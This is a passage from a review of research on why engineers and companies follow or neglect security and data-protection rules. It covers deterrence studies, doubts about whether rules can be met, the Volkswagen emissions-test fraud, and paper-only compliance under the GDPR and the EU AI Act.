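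These comparisons unfairly favour attitudes, because an employee's attitude towards complying is very close to the intention to comply, and the two would be expected to go together. Knowing that people who approve of a policy intend to follow it does little to explain why some people approve of it.

Security culture, meaning the habits and expectations about security that people in an organisation share, raises a similar problem. Cram and colleagues had no separate category for it, but several of their factors belong to it, including other people's expectations and the commitment of top management (which rests on only three studies). Culture could plausibly explain compliance instead of fear of punishment, because an engineer whose colleagues all clean up their backups may do so without ever thinking about an inspector. But researchers sometimes include compliance in their definition of culture.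 *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) defines compliance as the extent to which following security policies is part of the organisation's culture. A measure built that way can't show that culture causes compliance.

The newest meta-analysis, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in press), supports the general ranking with far more data, drawn from 183 studies. It finds that informal controls, meaning pressure from colleagues and employees' own self-control, are generally more effective than formal ones. The effect of informal controls is also largely stable, while that of formal controls varies with national culture, how specific the policy is and how researchers measured behaviour.

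Liu and colleagues also find that formal controls affect compliance indirectly by shaping informal ones. If a company checks its backups every quarter, its engineers may come to regard clean backups as normal and to disapprove of anyone who neglects them. A researcher who then compares inspections with norms will credit norms with an effect that inspections started. *A summary of prior studies* lists a survey by Aurigemma and Mattson with a similar result, in which sanctions affected compliance intention only through attitudes. *Exploring the Drivers of Information Security Policy Compliance Among Contingent Employees* (2026) assumes the same order in its model, where certainty of detection influences attitudes first. If this order is right, culture and enforcement are partly stages of one process, and asking which matters more makes little sense.

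### Problems with the questionnaires

Siponen and colleagues reviewed the same literature by counting how many studies supported the claim that sanctions deter, and they are much less convinced than Trang and Brendel. Of 67 empirical studies, 26 fully supported the claim, 27 partly supported it and 14 did not support it.

Counting significant results is crude because a small study can easily miss a real effect, but small samples don't explain this record very well. In a survey of 200 people, a correlation of .33 would nearly always reach statistical significance, while one of .11 usually would not. Many of the researchers also tested sanctions alongside norms and other factors, and controlling for these can remove a correlation or even reverse it. Herath and Rao, for example, reported that more severe punishment went with a weaker intention to comply once they took social pressure into account,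 while Trang and Brendel record a positive correlation of about .25 for the same survey. The meta-analysis and the count can therefore both be right, because expected punishment usually goes with better compliance but often adds little to what other beliefs predict.

Researchers' questions about punishment don't always measure the doubt that engineers express. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, started with three questions about the certainty of formal sanctions but dropped the only one that covered the overall chance of punishment after a violation. The two they kept cover the chance of a sanction or reprimand if management learned of the violation, so they leave out the chance of detection. Someone who is sure that nobody will ever look in the backups would still score high on both if they were also sure that discovery would bring a reprimand.

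Same-source bias is a bigger problem because it affects almost the whole field. Of the 53 studies in *A summary of prior studies*, 49 rely entirely on self-reports. To take an invented but not extreme figure, suppose that a general tendency to give responsible-sounding answers accounts for 15% of the variation in people's answers about punishment and 15% in their answers about compliance. A true correlation of .21 would then appear as .33, and expected certainty of punishment would seem to account for about 11% of the variation in compliance when it really accounts for about 4%.

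Researchers test for this bias. Siponen and Vance put their questions in random order and checked whether a single factor could account for most of the variation in the answers. The largest factor accounted for 37%, which they took as a sign that bias was not an issue, though they acknowledged that other researchers increasingly contest the test. They also checked that no two measures had a correlation above .90. These checks would detect bias that dominated the answers, but they could easily miss the 15% in the example above, which would be enough to inflate a modest correlation.

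The measures of compliance are weak too. Of the 25 studies that Cram and colleagues combined, 21 measured intended compliance and five measured what they call actual compliance (one measured both), but "actual" means only that employees agreed with a statement such as "I comply with the policy". Trang and Brendel found similar correlations for invented scenarios and questions about real behaviour, and conclude that scenarios work about as well. But their category of real behaviour includes employees' expectations of what they would do at their own workplace, so they were mostly comparing two kinds of statement and can't show whether either matches observed compliance. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, what developers said often didn't match their code.

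Another weakness, Siponen and colleagues point out, is that researchers have usually surveyed employees only once, although people learn about punishment from experience and from watching others, and may change their minds. A single survey would combine the answers of new employees who have only read the policy with those of employees who have watched it go unenforced for ten years. Among 84 articles, Siponen and colleagues found only one field experiment on punishment and actual policy violations.

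Some of the weaknesses could hide a real effect instead of exaggerating it. If nearly everyone in a company thinks punishment is very unlikely, their answers hardly vary and can't predict much. Siponen and colleagues give the example of using public Wi-Fi for work. If no employee has ever been punished for it, a survey that finds no deterrent effect shows only that the company never created a deterrent. An engineer could reasonably read such a result as support for the hypothesis, since a rule that nobody expects to be enforced has failed to change anyone's behaviour.

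### Excuses

Criminologists use the term "neutralisation" for the arguments by which people persuade themselves that a violation is acceptable. In the original theory, Sykes and Matza (1957) described people using these arguments before the act, to free themselves from guilt. But people can also produce them afterwards, for instance by claiming that a rule they have broken can't be enforced.

Siponen and Vance brought the idea into security research. They gave each employee one of three stories. In the first, a manager who is about to travel copies a database of customers' credit card numbers to a USB drive, although the company forbids copying such data to unencrypted drives. In the second, a worker leaves a workstation logged in for colleagues on a manager's orders. In the third, a worker shares a password with a co-worker who needs a file. The employees estimated how likely they were to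 do the same and said how far they accepted excuses, such as that breaking the policy is all right "to get a job done" or that it is less wrong if the policy is too restrictive.

Intention to break the policy correlated more strongly with accepting excuses (.34 to .66 across the six types of excuse) than with expecting formal sanctions (−.28). Employees who accepted more excuses also expected less punishment, so the two are hard to separate. When we use Siponen and Vance's published correlations to control for only the excuse about getting work done, the correlation between formal sanctions and intention shrinks from −.28 to about −.08. In their own full model, formal and informal sanctions were no longer significant.

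Vance and colleagues got a similar result from 615 employees of one multinational company in 48 countries. They multiplied each person's rating of the certainty of sanctions by their rating of the severity, as the expected-punishment model requires. Before they added excuses to the model, including sanctions explained about five percentage points more of the variation, but neither formal nor informal sanctions were significant in the final model. Moral beliefs had by far the strongest effect. The researchers estimated a response rate of only about 12%, and they again measured what people said they would do.

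Doubts about enforcement may be more than excuses. None of the statements that Siponen and Vance used is about whether a rule can be enforced. The closest are that a policy is unreasonable, too restrictive or takes too long to follow, which are doubts about whether the rule can be met or deserves to be. "Nobody will check" is also a poor excuse, since it gives people a reason not to be afraid but no reason not to feel guilty. "Nobody enforces this against anyone else" is a better excuse, because it makes the rule seem unfair. That was the third doubt about the backups, and the surveys hardly measure it.

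The order of events is also unknown. An engineer might doubt that anyone will inspect the backups, neglect them for that reason, and then tell colleagues that the rule was unrealistic. In a survey, this engineer would look the same as one who forgot about the backups and invented both reasons later. Controlling statistically for the excuse would be right for the second engineer but misleading for the first, because it would remove part of the effect of the original doubt.

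Fear of punishment may also interact with the excuses people accept for breaking rules. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) surveyed 246 employees in the UK about removable drives and unsafe links. Sanctions were less strongly related to the intention to comply among people who accepted more excuses, but strict sanctions also offset some of the effect of the excuses. If this holds for conduct as well as intention, an authority that inspected more often would have some influence even on engineers who already have an excuse.

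### From an employer's policy to public law

A relationship found in surveys of employees who disagree about whether their boss would catch them may not hold among managers who all think a GDPR fine is very unlikely. Employees who say that punishment is likely may be thinking of a chance of one in two, while beliefs about GDPR fines may range from one in a hundred to one in many thousands. An employer can read the logs, identify the person who copied the database and reprimand that person the same week. A data protection authority is slower and more distant, and it fines the organisation.

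The model's predictions are implausible at such low probabilities. A manager who assumed the 2025 average chance of one fine for every 14,000 businesses, and a fine of €10 million, would calculate an expected loss of about €700 a year and refuse to spend even €1,000 on compliance. Companies that break the rules are more likely than average to be fined, but even at 50 times the average chance, the expected loss would be about €36,000, far below the €200,000 for the backups. Yet most of the professionals noyb surveyed thought that companies mostly comply with the core rules. Either managers greatly overestimate the chance of a fine, or they comply largely for other reasons, such as customers' demands, professional pride or a wish to avoid a scandal.

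People may also see the rules in the two settings as differing in legitimacy. Siponen and colleagues argue that deterrence assumes people share an acceptance of the rule, and that employees may regard a ban on weak passwords or personal browsing as pointless. People may accept a law against selling medical records more readily, so that norms and fear both encourage compliance. They could view an obscure duty to edit backups more like the password rule.

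A few studies examine situations closer to breaking public rules. In *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021) asked future auditors whether they would alter their working papers to hide a security weakness in a client's accounting system. Doing so would break professional standards and could end an auditor's career. Expected sanctions were important in reducing their intention to do so, although some could still excuse the act by blaming pressure from a supervisor. Engineers who ignore a data protection rule rarely risk their careers, so the result may overstate how much an ordinary fine on their employer would deter them.

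Siponen and colleagues also mention two studies of how citizens respond to government sanctions online, and both supported deterrence. In one, by Stoycheff and others, government surveillance discouraged piracy but also discouraged people from discussing politics. Fear of an authority could similarly discourage engineers from lawful work, for example collecting data that they are allowed to use to find security faults.

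The closest match to the hypothesis is a survey on data protection rules in German hospitals that Foth published in 2016. Trang and Brendel record correlations with compliance of .400 for certainty and .350 for severity among the survey's 557 respondents. According to *A summary of prior studies*, Foth's own analysis found that people who thought detection more certain had a stronger intention to comply, while severity had no significant effect. This is direct evidence that doubt about detection goes with a weaker intention to follow a public law on personal data. But Foth measured beliefs about detection and intention to comply in the same questionnaire, surveyed hospital staff rather than engineers, and did so before the GDPR's fines applied.

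## Doubting that a rule can be met in practice

An engineer who is sure that an inspector will come may still leave a task undone because they believe it can't succeed. The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1985 and developed in 1991, is an account of how such a belief could affect conduct. Several researchers have used it to study engineers who work on privacy.

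### Attitude, norms and control

According to the theory, a person's intention depends on three things, which Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, apply to engineers. The engineer's attitude covers both whether the work seems useful and whether it seems pleasant. The subjective norm is what the engineer thinks bosses and colleagues expect. Perceived behavioural control is how easy or difficult the engineer expects the work to be, including whether the decision is theirs to make. In its simplest form:

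intention = *a* × attitude + *b* × norm + *c* × control

Researchers estimate the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from survey data. A large *c* would mean that, among engineers with the same attitude and the same pressure from colleagues, those who feel more in control intend to do more.

Control also affects behavior directly. Suppose an engineer strongly intends to delete a customer's data from the backups, and their boss wants this too, but the engineer doesn't have permission to change the backups. The data won't be deleted. Perceived control can predict this failure because the engineer correctly believes that they lack permission. Confidence may also matter, because if two engineers have equally strong intentions, the more confident one will probably keep trying for longer after a first attempt fails.

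A second engineer has the permission but wrongly believes that nobody can edit the backup format, so never tries. A survey would record low control and poor compliance for both engineers. Showing them a company that has solved the problem would help only the second.

### When punishment is certain

The expected-punishment model assumed that a company which pays for the work will then comply. If the work might fail, the managers also have to consider *q*, their estimate of the chance that it succeeds. With *C* as the cost of the work, *p* as the chance of a fine and *F* as its size, trying is worthwhile when

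*C* < *q* × *p* × *F*

With the earlier figures of €200,000 for the work and €10 million for the fine, managers who put the chance of a fine at 3% will pay for the work only if they think it has at least a two-thirds chance of succeeding. If they think a fine is certain, a 2% chance of success is enough. Heavy and certain punishment can therefore overcome a lot of doubt, but not a belief that success is impossible, because the expected benefit of trying is then zero whatever the fine.

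This assumes that a failed attempt earns no credit. When authorities set a fine under the GDPR, they consider what the company did to protect people, so an honest attempt may be worth making even if it fails. Managers who don't know or believe this have less reason to try.

Managers who doubt that they can comply may also consider hiding the violation. Suppose that a fine is certain for any company that openly fails, and that the managers think the work has an even chance of success. Trying to comply would cost them €5.2 million on average: €200,000 for the work and half of a €10 million fine. If they could hide the violation for €50,000, with a 5% chance of being caught, that would cost €550,000 on average. Even if the penalty for deception were four times the ordinary fine, hiding would cost only about €2 million. A higher fine doesn't solve this problem unless the authority is also likely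 to detect deception.

### What engineers say about control

Spiekermann, Korunovska and Langheinrich (2019), in *Inside the Organization*, surveyed 124 engineers with questions based on Ajzen's theory. They recruited the engineers through the mailing list of a conference on ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday objects and places). Just over three-quarters were professional engineers and the rest were doctoral students.

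Bednar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the survey, report that 66% of the engineers said they could build privacy mechanisms into their systems if they wanted to, and only 26% thought they lacked the knowledge. But 52% said they didn't have the autonomy to do so, and only 22% thought time was not a problem. Overall, 37% felt they lacked sufficient control. Engineers in higher positions generally felt more in control, although 31% of them said their level of autonomy made the work difficult.

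Most of these engineers, then, had more doubts about whether they had enough authority and time than about the technology. Their employers could give them more of both. If managers came to expect an inspection, they might give engineers more time for privacy, and the engineers would then see the rules as more achievable, even if their own views about punishment hadn't changed. A survey of engineers alone would miss that effect of enforcement.

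The survey gives little support to the idea that a sense of futility makes engineers care less. Agreeing that efforts to fully secure a system are often futile, because good hackers can get round any security, had a correlation of only −.10 with finding privacy work useful and −.04 with enjoying it. Neither is statistically significant, which in a sample of 124 requires a correlation of about .18 in either direction. Believing that transparency matters more than privacy had much stronger correlations, of −.36 and −.41. However, agreement with the futility statement is a poor measure of whether engineers think a rule can be met, because an engineer can accept that no system is perfectly secure and still think that a particular legal duty is easy to meet.

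Spiekermann and colleagues conclude that a sense of personal responsibility and a few character traits largely made the positive difference. That suggests perceived control matters less than the number of complaints about it would imply. The study relied on engineers' own accounts, so it is evidence about what they believe and what they say they do.

Bednar and colleagues interviewed a more experienced group before the GDPR applied. Its six members were four senior systems engineers and two heads of academic software groups, who together had more than 60 years of experience at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft or at leading research laboratories. All six found privacy problems hard to solve technically. Some doubted whether privacy was feasible at all, and some pointed out that other people could break or override any mechanism an engineer built.

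The engineers also contradicted themselves. The researchers counted eight comments that technology could protect privacy, but the people who made them voiced doubts elsewhere in the interview. One engineer claimed to have made a design decision alone but said at another point that there was no such autonomy. If these people had filled in a questionnaire on whether privacy was achievable, they might have answered differently an hour later.

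Several interviewees thought legislators had to settle the law before engineers could do much, although the EU had adopted a data protection directive in 1995. That belief was convenient because it made privacy someone else's responsibility. But the engineers also described lawyers who didn't understand the technology and made demands that seemed unreasonable, which gave the engineers some grounds for doubting that anyone could meet them.

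If lack of authority is the main obstacle, more training won't do much good. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about software engineers' ethical concerns in general. In *It's about power*, they argue that engineers need the power, including collective power, to resolve a problem, and that teaching them to recognise it isn't enough.

### Whether anyone can be sure of complying

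More authority doesn't remove every doubt, though. For *Encoding Privacy*, Grover (2022) interviewed 14 technical workers who had been responsible for complying with the GDPR or California's privacy law, the CCPA. Eight were engineers, and the others worked in data, design, product management or compliance. The engineers said they had a lot of autonomy, often because nobody else in the company understood the work or wanted to do it. They still doubted they could ever be sure they had complied.

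One reason was that they depended on other companies' software. An engineer who built a privacy switch for a mobile app could confirm that the app sent the user's choice to an outside service and got a response, but couldn't see what the service then did with the user's data. An engineer in this position can do everything the employer asks and still not know whether the data is safe.

Some engineers also doubted that they could comply because the law was vague. A lead engineer at a very large technology company had never met anyone with a concrete grasp of what compliance meant. Several participants aimed for the "spirit" of the law instead of trying to satisfy each requirement. It is unclear whether this lowered their standards. For example, an engineer at a non-profit organisation avoided Facebook and Google tools that the GDPR allowed, but didn't bother to automate people's access to their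 own data.

None of the 14 had gone back to check their work. At one company, a fault in the opt-out code turned off tracking for every user, and nobody noticed for a week. The company was losing data it wanted, so it had a strong reason to look. If the fault had instead kept tracking people who had opted out, it might have lasted much longer.

Engineers who think that nobody can prove compliance may check less, because they have little reason to look for proof. But the same people also described weak enforcement. One thought there was very little chance that anyone would sue the company, and another said that nobody could question the team's work. Grover measured what people believed and what they said they had done, and we can't separate doubt about proving compliance from doubt about enforcement using the interviews.

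### Belief and ability among 30 developers

A programming test can show whether other people succeed at a task that some call impossible. In the laboratory study by Horstmann and colleagues, the 30 developers had to build two features for the health app besides the deletion request. One had to let doctors search for treatments without exposing other doctors' patients, and the other had to send advertisements only to users who had agreed to receive them.

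Of the 90 features, 11 fully complied, or 12.2%. The table gives the number of fully compliant features in each group.

| Group (ten developers each) | Deletion, including backups | Doctors' search | Advertisements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 30 |
| Told to comply | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 of 29 |
| Told to comply, with an expert | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 of 30 |

The second group's total is out of 29 because the researchers excluded one advertising feature that didn't follow the task. The success rates were about 3%, 10% and 23%, so support seems to help, but the study was too small to establish this. In the first group, one developer produced at least one compliant feature, compared with five in the group with an expert. If support had no effect, a gap at least that large between two groups of ten would occur about one time in seven.

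Only four of the ten developers who could chat with the expert did so. Three of those four produced five of the group's seven compliant features. The expert's advice may have worked, or developers who already cared about privacy may have been more likely to ask. One developer who asked whether the data also had to be removed from the backups thought the answer was fairly obvious.

Some developers doubted that the tasks could be done lawfully. In the interviews afterwards, six saw privacy problems with the doctors' search but weren't sure how to solve them or whether they could be solved. Six developers had complied, five of them by reusing a permission system already in the app. So for this feature, at least, doubts about whether a solution existed were mistaken, and an example would have been enough to correct them.

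It is less clear whether developers could have complied when building the advertising feature. Thirteen built a working version without a consent check, and two included a check but hadn't finished the rest of the feature. Asking users for consent is routine to program, and the developers used on average less than three and a half of the five hours available. But some did run short of time, and none of the 30 participants produced a version that both worked and complied, which would support a developer who called the task impossible in an afternoon.

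People did not always do what they knew was needed. In the interviews, 28 of the 30 said patients' data shouldn't be available to every doctor, and 22 named consent as the main issue with the advertisements. When they explained their code, 14 mentioned inexperience with the technology, 10 pointed to code already in the app that they didn't consider their responsibility, and four mentioned lack of time. One said compliance had seemed like too much work.

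Developers also rated how confident they were that their solutions complied. Counting a partly compliant feature as half, the 12 who had no confidence averaged 0.42 compliant features out of three, the seven who were slightly confident averaged 0.21, and the eight who were moderately confident averaged 0.75. The two who were very confident averaged 1.25, but the only extremely confident developer had none. Confidence was therefore a poor indicator of observed compliance. The developers gave these ratings after the work, so the figures show how well people judge their own code. To find out whether doubt reduces effort, researchers would need to ask developers how confident they are before they start.

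### Which AI Act duties seem achievable

Practitioners discussing the EU AI Act complain more about unclear duties than about impossible ones. Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese (2024), in *Voices from the Frontline*, interviewed 21 companies while the EU was still working on the law. The companies viewed it positively overall, but they wanted more staff, more information and more detailed rules. Money and better guidance could largely resolve these complaints about achievability.

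Studies differ on whether paperwork is a serious obstacle. *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Liebl and Klein in which most practitioners thought they could manage record-keeping, technical documentation and human oversight. The companies in Koh and colleagues' study found documentation a burden, but a company can find a task tedious and still complete it. Even in Liebl and Klein's survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents called most of the requirements straightforward.

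Lawo and colleagues interviewed seven people in July and August 2024, around the time the Act came into force. All were men living in Germany, and only one was an engineer by job title. They described several obstacles. The law requires human oversight, for instance, but one interviewee didn't know whether that meant someone on duty around the clock or someone who reads a report on Mondays. Another explained that developers need large and varied datasets to avoid bias, while data protection law limits what they can collect. The engineer feared that a young company could go bankrupt if it trained a large model on the wrong data and had to retrain it.

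Of these, better guidance would remove only the lack of clarity about oversight. Retraining a large model would still be expensive however clearly the law was written, and resolving the conflict over data might require changing one of the laws or developing a new technical method.

A product manager at a retail software company doubted instead that the Act could be enforced. The manager said that the Act as currently worded "can't be checked at all" and that some companies would ignore it if nobody came to inspect them. This doubt has the same origin as the doubts about achievability. If a duty is too vague for an engineer to know when the work is finished, it is probably also too vague for an inspector to prove a violation. Clearer standards could therefore make both doubts less common, and a researcher who then saw compliance improve wouldn't know which change was responsible.

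Several of the companies had already found partial solutions. They used flowcharts to work out which rules applied to a product and reused the procedures they had built for the GDPR. These are reports of what companies did, and nobody checked whether their systems complied.

In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) asked about feasibility in more detail. They translated the Act into 12 tasks for agile teams, which build software in cycles of two or three weeks. The tasks covered roles, risk and quality, transparency, monitoring and the use of supervised test environments. Eleven practitioners rated how understandable, relevant and feasible each task was on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed their ratings in interviews in October and November 2025.

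The practitioners found the tasks understandable and relevant, but their views on feasibility varied with their organisations' maturity. An engineer at a company with clear roles and established reviews can add a risk check to an existing meeting, but elsewhere would first have to persuade colleagues to hold one. This resembles what the 124 engineers said about autonomy, and is another reason organisations could differ in both doubt and compliance without either causing the other.

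The practitioners rated 12 tasks that the researchers had designed to be practical, so the ratings may make the law itself look easier to follow than it is. The practitioners also gave their ratings before they had to fulfil the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. Schrader and colleagues therefore measured expectations, and an organisation may find when it tries a task that it is less feasible than it thought.

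### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is one of the few cases with evidence of both the doubt that a rule could be met and the conduct. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and accepted a detailed statement of facts as part of its plea.

According to that statement, Volkswagen employees were designing a new diesel engine for the American market in about 2006. The United States was about to introduce stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Supervisors realised they couldn't design an engine that would meet the new limits and also attract enough customers. Engineers working under them then wrote software that could recognise the official emissions test.

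The software could recognize a test because regulators published the exact pattern of speeds that a car follows in it. When a car followed that pattern, the software ran the emissions controls fully and the car passed. On the road, the software reduced those controls, and emissions sometimes rose to about 35 times the limit.

Some engineers objected. In November 2006 they explained the software to a more senior supervisor, who decided to continue the project and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. Some years later, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, so they improved how the software detected tests, partly by using the steering wheel's position. Volkswagen sold roughly 590,000 diesel vehicles with cheating software in the United States and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

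In this case, doubt that the limit could be met redirected the engineers' effort, rather than reducing it, from meeting the limit to passing the test. They needed the software because they could be certain that regulators would test the cars, and a car that openly failed could not go on sale. The supervisors must also have thought that regulators were unlikely to discover the deception, because the software would have been useless if anyone measured emissions on the road. The case therefore combines doubt that the rule could be met with doubt that it could be enforced, as in the example of the company that hides its violation.

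The limit was unattainable only within commercial constraints. When researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel vehicles on the road in 2013, two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, but a BMW generally stayed within it. This shows that engineers could meet the limit if a company accepted a higher cost. The BMW was larger and more expensive, so the test doesn't show that Volkswagen could have sold a compliant small car at the price it wanted, but the company could have stayed out of that part of the American market.

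For engineers on the project, however, the price and launch date were fixed, and a compliant engine may have been impossible within those constraints. Some engineers objected, but they couldn't change the constraints. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software, was later sentenced to 40 months in prison.

We can't tell from this case how often doubt leads to fraud. We know about it because researchers and regulators discovered it, and companies that doubted they could meet a limit and then met it, or withdrew their product, attract much less attention. The statement of facts is good evidence of what the software did, but somewhat weaker evidence of exactly what each supervisor believed in 2006, because prosecutors and the company's lawyers agreed on it about ten years after the decision.

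### Correct complaints and bargaining positions

People who say that a rule is impossible to meet may be right, or they may want a weaker rule. In Liebl and Klein's survey, 16% of AI start-ups said they were considering stopping AI development or moving it outside the EU. Saying so in a survey costs a company nothing and might influence legislators, while moving would be expensive. Most practitioners in the survey did not intend to move.

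One of Lawo and colleagues' interviewees, who worked for an industry association, complained that nobody had defined terms such as "safe" and "human-centric" AI, and recommended that companies join the committees that write the technical standards. The complaint was reasonable, but the association also had an interest in making it, because companies on those committees can argue for definitions that suit their existing products.

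A complaint is more believable when the person making it has nothing to gain from the audience. Volkswagen told American customers and regulators that its diesels were clean, so its supervisors' private view that the cars couldn't meet the limit was not an attempt to get the limit relaxed. Similarly, Grover quotes an admission in a leaked Facebook document from 2022 that the company didn't have enough control over its data to promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose, even though regulators expected companies to make such promises.

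Facebook's admission was probably accurate, but the company had built those systems itself. A former employee told the news site Vice that Facebook also had an excuse for keeping so much data because it didn't know where the data was. A regulator that accepted the complaint because it was true would have rewarded the company for designing its systems badly, but demanding immediate compliance might have led Facebook to give false assurances. The regulator could instead set a deadline for rebuilding the systems and inspect them along the way, which would allow for the technical problem without excusing the company from solving it.

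The best way to test whether a rule can be met is often to look at similar organisations. If another company with the same database and a similar budget deletes customers' data from its backups, the rule is achievable, although a particular engineer may still lack the time or permission. If no company has managed it, an authority could ask the engineers what tools, time or permission they would need. If the company supplies these and the deletions begin, the complaint that the rule was impractical was probably correct. If the company supplies them but then finds a new reason for delay, the complaint was more likely bargaining.

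## How companies comply on paper without changing the product

An engineer's doubt about a rule affects a product only if the engineer has some say in what the company builds. Lawyers, managers and clients often decide how a company will respond to a rule before any engineer starts work on it. A product may therefore follow or break a rule regardless of what its engineers think of the rule.

### From an engineer's belief to the product

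Before a company deletes a former customer's data from its backups, someone has to work out what the law requires, pay for the work, prioritize it, write the code and check the result. *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy* (Saha, Stäcker and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of who does each task, based on interviews with 15 software developers in the EU and the UK.

Lawyers and data protection officers usually interpret the law. At a British company that sells personnel software, a software architect turned their written requirements into programming tasks, but also had to check what was possible in the databases and backups. Doubt about whether a rule can be met could matter a lot here. If the architect wrongly believes that nobody can edit the backups, the lawyers may have no way to spot the mistake. Developers have less influence over other legal questions. One at a German property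 company described proposing tools that seemed fine but that the lawyers strongly advised against.

Some people get their interpretation of privacy law from online forums. *The Role of Online Forums in Developer Understanding of Privacy Law* (Haghighi, LaChance and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 223 users of Reddit forums about privacy regulation. Most had lawyers at their own company, yet the majority occasionally looked for outside advice, and some acted on what they read with little or no checking. Replies on the forums sometimes contradicted each other, so two engineers with the same question could reach different conclusions about what the law requires. Because respondents were recruited on Reddit and included lawyers and privacy officers, we can't tell from the survey how common this is among engineers.

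Managers, and sometimes clients, control the budget. The British architect's clients resisted privacy requirements that made the software do less, and saw little value in work that "doesn't make them money". Beliefs about enforcement matter here, but mainly those of whoever is paying. Deng and colleagues found that people who work on responsible AI (fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns) often win support by citing the risk of breaking a regulation. An engineer who thinks no authority will ever check can hardly make that argument with conviction.

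Even compliance work with a budget can wait for years behind other work. Development teams often have a product owner who decides what they build next. A developer at a German online retailer said that the product owner, sometimes with others, also decided how the software handled data. Among noyb's respondents, 46% reported pressure from sales and marketing, which suggests that the people making these decisions are under pressure too. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.

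Engineers have the most freedom when they write the code. The developer at the German property company said that managers pass down feature requests without asking the lawyers, so a developer has to notice any legal problem and take it back up the hierarchy. One legally vulnerable feature would probably have gone live if this developer had kept quiet. The developer imagined that a "€10,000 warning notice" would follow and expected to take some of the blame. A colleague who thought that nobody would notice could have said nothing. This account is one of the few in which an individual engineer's expectation of punishment seems to affect what the company does.

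A good review would catch that colleague's omission. The British architect had to prove to a client, through tests, that certain people's data could no longer identify them, and an engineer's private doubts make little difference when the work is checked that way. But developers told Saha and colleagues that their companies had no structured way to keep a privacy policy accurate as the software changed. Unless there was an audit, the companies relied on a developer to take the initiative. *Who Speaks for Ethics* (2025) describes such reliance on individuals as unsustainable without organisational support.

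### When engineers object

Managers can overrule an engineer who does speak up. Widder and colleagues asked 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work, and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer had to write software that rounded the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners flood insurance. The engineer suggested a third answer, "maybe", for houses on the boundary. The client didn't care, and the engineer's manager threatened dismissal, so the engineer resigned.

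Another engineer worked on an app that tracked employees on their own phones, and proposed switching off the tracking when employees left the site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but refused the change because it was too much work. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project, so resigning may have had more effect than the proposal.

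Some objections succeed. An engineer who refused to release a rushed update to hospital software made the managers reconsider. Another found an error in a safety simulation for cranes, and the company investigated at once because a series of crane accidents had made everyone nervous. An engineer with savings, seniority or other job offers can take more risks than one whose visa depends on the job.

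Engineers who can't change a decision can still do the work badly. One respondent, asked to help emails get past spam filters, deliberately built a poor version. Another only pretended to finish a task. These engineers were resisting work they thought was wrong, but an engineer who thinks a privacy rule is pointless could do the same. A half-finished deletion tool may look complete to a manager who can't read the code.

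Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers with ethical concerns, so their study can't show how often managers overrule engineers. Most of the concerns were about harm rather than a particular law. In a broader survey of 421 developers, over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether they had objected at the time.

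### Why documents change and products don't

In symbolic compliance, a company's policies, documents and reviews formally satisfy a rule but leave the product unchanged. The idea is older than AI regulation. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who set up personnel procedures in response to vague anti-discrimination law. Courts treated the procedures as evidence that an employer had taken care, even where its practices had stayed the same. Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy.

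Companies that expect enforcement can still comply only on paper if they think the authority will read documents more often than it inspects systems. Suppose that clearing its backups would cost a company €200,000. Its managers see a 2% chance that the authority will ask for the company's erasure policy and, if it asks, a 5% chance that it will also inspect the backups. Without a policy, the company would be fined €10 million whenever the authority asked, so its expected loss is €200,000. Writing a policy costs €5,000 and cuts that expected loss to €10,000, because the authority would then fine the company only if it inspected the backups. The managers write the policy but don't clear the backups, since clearing them would cost far more than the remaining €10,000.

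If the authority asked twice as many companies for their policies but still opened the backups in only one case in 20, the remaining expected loss would rise to €20,000, far less than the work would cost. If it opened the backups every time it asked for a policy, the expected loss would be €200,000 even at the original rate of requests, and clearing the backups would start to look worthwhile.

Many developers in Saha and colleagues' study thought their companies put business interests first, one of three main reasons they gave for the gap between privacy policies and what the software does. A senior architect at a large British media company said of the lawyers and privacy team, "It's all about making sure the business can't get criticized". Several developers felt that privacy became a priority only when the company was likely to face serious consequences, especially damage to its reputation.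 That fits the calculation above, in which managers respond to a threat as cheaply as they can.

Another reason was a lack of resources, including time, money for security tools, clear procedures and people who understood both law and software. An engineer at a British start-up half expected that a privacy specialist, if the company ever hired one, would say everything was wrong. The company's policy could be inaccurate even if no one there was cynical.

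Developers also described practices that discouraged people from raising problems. Some companies brought in lawyers late or gave developers no direct contact with them. Lawyers deliberately wrote broad policies and checked more for legal risk than for whether the privacy measures worked. At a large German research organisation, anyone who raised a question about data had to go through what one developer called "this huge chain" of people, so a developer facing a deadline might well decide not to ask.

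Developers try to close the gaps by telling the lawyers when a new tool will collect data, documenting where the data goes, and turning legal requirements into code and tests. One helped write a glossary so that lawyers and programmers could understand each other. Another asked ChatGPT to look for GDPR problems in the privacy policies of outside tools, which saves time but is a weak check if nobody reads the policies afterwards.

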